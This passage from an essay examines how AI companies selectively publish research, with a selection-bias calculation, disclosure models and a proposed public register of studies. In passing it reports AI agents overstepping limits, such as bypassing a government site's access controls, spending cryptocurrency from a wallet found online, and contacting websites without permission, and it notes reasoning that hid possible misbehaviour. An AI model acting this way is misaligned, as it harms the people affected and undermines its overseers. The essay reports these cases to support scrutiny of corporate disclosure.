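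Fashion is another explanation, and newer data support it. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%. Only 0.8% of the safety papers used evidence from deployed systems, compared with 4.8% of the ethics papers. Nearly all the safety papers relied on automated measurements.

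These figures cover everyone who publishes at the conferences, so they can't show whether companies behave differently from the rest of the field. But if ethics research held its share across the field while company work on bias declined, a general loss of interest can't fully explain the decline. Companies may have moved their researchers to work closer to their products.

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found even less research on harm to users. Ten papers were on threats to people's thinking or mental health. Of these, two were about addiction and none was about deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising. Companies also wrote little about these subjects in the documents they published about their own models.

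Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons besides profit. Regulations push companies to focus on other risks, such as discrimination and illegal content. A violent sentence is easy to spot in a model's output, while addiction develops over many conversations. Researchers also prefer problems on which they can make quick progress, and academics tend to follow the companies' lead. Chalkidis and Søgaard offer these reasons as their own judgement and didn't test them. Their count also leaves out psychology and medical journals, where a study of addiction would fit better.

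Universities aren't fully independent of companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) cites an estimate that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies. If such ties steer academics away from some subjects, the 6% also partly reflects company influence.

Even a large number of papers on a risky subject can fail to examine the company's own part in it. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found ties to industry in 49% of the published research it studied. Those ties were most common in work on why users share misinformation and less common in work on how the platforms operate. A similar count for AI would need to separate papers about how people misuse chatbots from papers about how companies design them.

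Companies may also be publishing less overall. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since fallen. That fits with Google DeepMind's reported delays to papers and with evidence that researchers publish less after moving to companies. But Strauss and colleagues found that output also fell between 2023 and 2024 at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, where no company had imposed an embargo.

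Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between companies and universities with papers from 2026. A better version would include system cards and company blog posts, and would have people read the papers instead of searching them for keywords.

### Bad news that companies did publish

Companies have published many findings that make their models look bad. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 24 publicly documented cases of AI agents misbehaving, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR notes that the public descriptions often contain very little detail. A company with no cases on the list may have better-behaved agents, or may publish less about them.

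In July 2026 OpenAI described an internal model that misbehaved so badly that the company took it offline while it built new safeguards. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz called the report remarkably candid. When OpenAI launched its new model, Astra, in September, it also made the awkward disclosure that the model's written reasoning revealed much less about possible misbehaviour (Fortune, 2026).

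OpenAI then set up a public page for such incidents. It posted six reports in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*), and by mid-October the page had 19 (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one case, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet it had found online, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

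The page is good evidence that OpenAI doesn't hide everything embarrassing, but it came late. Most of the incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI often didn't discover them until months later. It also announced its plan for the page under pressure. OpenAI's agents had written to several internet sites without permission, and Reuters reported that the company had known for weeks and kept quiet, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI replied that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents.

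OpenAI has published some findings from real conversations too. It used AI models to look for chats in which users became unhappier, and then for anything ChatGPT had done wrong. It found that these chats were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of its own rules for model behaviour. The finding is unflattering, but a ratio alone doesn't show how common the violations are.

### Which bad news gets out

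Most of these disclosures are about a model that did something its developers didn't want. This is probably the easiest kind of bad news to publish, because the company usually found the problem itself and can announce a fix in the same post. Such a disclosure also makes the model look powerful, which a finding that a chatbot made teenagers lonelier would not do. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI kept its July report off its main account because it worried that people would take the report for hype.

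Findings about harm to users are rarer. The main exception is OpenAI's figures on users in distress, which it published while facing a lawsuit over a suicide. It is even harder to find a company paper reporting that named customers laid people off, that a rival's model was safer, or that an expensive safeguard didn't work. Some of these studies may never have been done, and a company might have good reasons not to name a customer.

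Bak-Coleman and colleagues offer an explanation that fits this pattern. A company may disclose a problem if it can survive the cost, as when a car maker recalls a faulty part. It has much more reason to stay silent when no remedy would preserve its profits, as with asbestos. Engineers can try to fix an agent that breaks into websites. But if lonely people use a chatbot for hours because it is so agreeable, fixing the problem may mean that they use the product less.

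The legal risk of being candid can change, however. California's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack cites OpenAI's own admissions that it lost control of agents during testing. Lawyers at other companies will have noticed, and some will probably advise against publishing a page like OpenAI's.

### How honest papers can add up to a false result

Suppose a company runs 20 studies of whether its chatbot makes people less lonely, and the chatbot actually has no effect. The results will still differ slightly because each study recruits different people. Say they follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of one point on a loneliness scale. About 10 studies will show some benefit and about 10 will show some harm.

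If a company runs 20 studies of a product that has no effect, and chance moves the results up or down with a standard deviation of 1 point, about 10 will show a benefit. If the company publishes only those 10, their average benefit will be about 0.8 points (√(2/π)). Each paper reports its result honestly, but together they show a benefit that doesn't exist. Running more studies doesn't fix this, because with 200 the company would publish about 100, the average would still be about 0.8 points, and readers would be more confident in it.

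The same calculation works for a chatbot that does harm or good:

| True effect on users | Share of studies published | Average of the published results |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of 0.5 points | 31% | 0.64 points of benefit |
| None | 50% | 0.80 points of benefit |
| Benefit of 1 point | 84% | 1.29 points of benefit |

In the published results, a harmful chatbot looks almost as good as a useless one, and both look good. Readers could tell them apart more easily if they knew how many studies were missing, because the company would withhold about 14 of its 20 studies of the harmful chatbot, compared with about 10 for the useless one.

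This is an extreme case, since real companies publish some unfavourable results. If the company released all the favourable results and half of the unfavourable ones, the average for the useless chatbot would fall from 0.8 to about 0.27, which is much more accurate but still too high.

The company can also choose what to measure. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of X, which studied whether fact-checking notes written by users reduced the spread of false posts. Its researchers counted only the sharing that happened after a note appeared, when most of the sharing was already over. They found a meaningful effect on the remaining sharing, but the effect on all sharing would have been much smaller.

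### When silence reveals bad news

Readers can sometimes guess what missing studies found and correct for their absence. Suppose everyone knows that a company has finished a study. The company can publish the result or keep quiet, but it can't lie. The result has a score from 0 (terrible for the company) to 1 (excellent), and every score is equally likely.

If outsiders learned nothing from a company's silence, they would guess that its score was 0.5. A company with a score of 0.7 would then do better to publish. But if every company above 0.5 publishes, the silent ones must score between 0 and 0.5, so outsiders guess 0.25. A company with a score of 0.4 then does better to publish too. The guess falls to 0.125, and this continues until only a company with the worst possible score has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) credits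 the idea to W. Kip Viscusi, Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman, who worked it out around 1980.

Companies do withhold information. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) models one reason, which is that outsiders often don't know whether a company has anything to report, so a company with bad news can pass for one with no news.

Let q be the probability that the company has a finding, and let t be the score below which it keeps quiet. Outsiders who hear nothing have two cases to consider:

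- The company has no finding. The probability of this is 1 − q, and their best guess is the average score, 0.5.
- The company has a finding below t. The probability of this is q × t, and such findings average t/2.

Their overall guess weights each case by its probability:

[(1 − q) × 0.5 + qt × t/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + qt]

A company whose finding scores exactly t gets t if it publishes and this guess if it doesn't. If one were higher, the company would have a reason to move its cut-off, so the two must be equal. Setting them equal and rearranging gives:

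qt²/2 + (1 − q)t − (1 − q)/2 = 0

If q is 0.5, t is about 0.41. To check this, suppose there are 100 companies and 50 of them have a finding. About 21 of those findings score below 0.41, with an average of about 0.21, and the companies that have them stay silent. The 50 companies with no finding are also silent and count as 0.5 each. The average for all 71 silent companies is about 0.41, which matches t.

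The table shows what happens as outsiders become surer that a finding exists.

| Probability that a company has a finding (q) | It withholds scores below (t) | Companies out of 100 with nothing to report | Companies out of 100 hiding a finding | Chance that a silent company is hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 90 | 5 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 50 | 21 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 10 | 22 | 68% |
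| 99% | 0.09 | 1 | 9 | 90% |

When few companies have findings, readers can infer very little from a company's silence, so it can hide almost any below-average result. When 90% of companies have findings, readers take silence as a sign of a bad result. Companies with middling results then publish to avoid suspicion, and only about the worst quarter of results stay hidden. *With a Grain of Salt* (2023) and Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* give the general result that the score below which companies withhold findings falls as companies become more likely to have them, whether or not every score is equally likely.

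Research on jobs is near the top of this table. People know that OpenAI has usage data, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone there has compared it with customers' payrolls, so the company can stay silent about layoffs without looking guilty. Misbehaviour by its agents moved down the table in the summer of 2026. After the Hugging Face attack and the Reuters report, people assumed that there were more incidents. That may be why OpenAI began to list them, though it may also have wanted to help other developers avoid the same problems.

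### Where the model goes wrong

Dye's model assumes that people are suitably suspicious of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in an experiment where some players held private information and could reveal it to others. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts. But many of the others weren't suspicious enough unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses about the withheld information. If outsiders always guess 0.5 when they hear nothing, a company can hide every result below 0.5, even when everyone knows it has a result.

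The model also leaves out the cost of publishing. A paper may help a competitor or give a lawyer something to quote. Smith's lecture covers models with a fixed cost for every disclosure. If scores run from 0 to 1, a company that is certain to have a finding will withhold any score below twice the cost. If publishing costs 0.1, the company hides the worst fifth of its results, and outsiders can't be sure whether it is protecting a secret or hiding a bad score. In a lawsuit, the worst findings would probably cost the most to publish, so the company would have even more reason to hide them.

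However, real companies disclose more bad news than such models predict, according to a study of financial forecasts that Smith mentions. Managers may want a reputation for frankness, or may fear a lawsuit for staying quiet. Both motives seem plausible for OpenAI's incident page.

### A public register of studies

A public register, like clinical trial registries, would list each study when it begins. An entry could give the question, the data, the main thing the researchers will measure and the expected end date. Later the company would add a link to the result, or explain why it had stopped the study or withheld the result.

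The register would remove a company's excuse that it has nothing to report, though it wouldn't force the company to publish anything. In Dye's model, the register raises q, the probability outsiders assign to a finding existing. If q rises from 50% to 90%, the share of findings that companies hide falls from 41% to 24%. If outsiders become certain and publishing costs nothing, hiding stops working. An entry that read "effect of our chatbot on call-centre staffing, finished in March, result withheld" would lead outsiders to ask what the company found and why it withheld the result.

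A register of planned studies would also help with the loneliness research. A reader who saw 20 entries but only six papers would know to distrust the six. Each entry would show what the company had planned to measure, so its researchers couldn't quietly switch to whichever measure looked best.

The main objection to a register is that companies might do less research. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, compared a rule that makes companies disclose what they know with one that lets them choose. For any given amount of knowledge, the mandatory rule is better for consumers. But companies learn more about their products' risks when they can withhold bad results, so the voluntary rule could be better overall. A register is milder than mandatory disclosure, but a company that expects its silence to look suspicious has some of the same reasons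 not to start a study.

Suppose a company would run 10 studies and publish the six most flattering if there were no study register, but would run only five and publish four if there were one. With the register, the public would see fewer papers but probably learn more from them. The company would know less about its product, though, and might miss a danger that it would otherwise have fixed without telling anyone. Requiring companies to study certain harms, such as effects on children, would reduce this problem.

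A register also needs enforcement. Dye (2013) assumed that companies with a legal duty to disclose still weigh the costs and benefits of obeying. If the fine is $1 million and the chance of getting caught is 5%, hiding a study costs $50,000 on average, which a large AI company would hardly notice. Medical journals can refuse to print trials that were not registered in advance, but an AI company can publish on its own website.

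AI research is also easier to hide than a drug trial. A drug company has to recruit patients and doctors, so many people know that the trial exists. An economist at an AI company can query last year's chat logs in an afternoon and register the study only if she likes the answer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues similarly point out that a company may have tried several versions of a design in private before declaring one in advance. A useful register would therefore have to cover access to the data as well as the finished study. Companies could log each time a researcher accessed usage data to study harm or employment, and an outside auditor could compare the log with the register without reading anyone's conversations.
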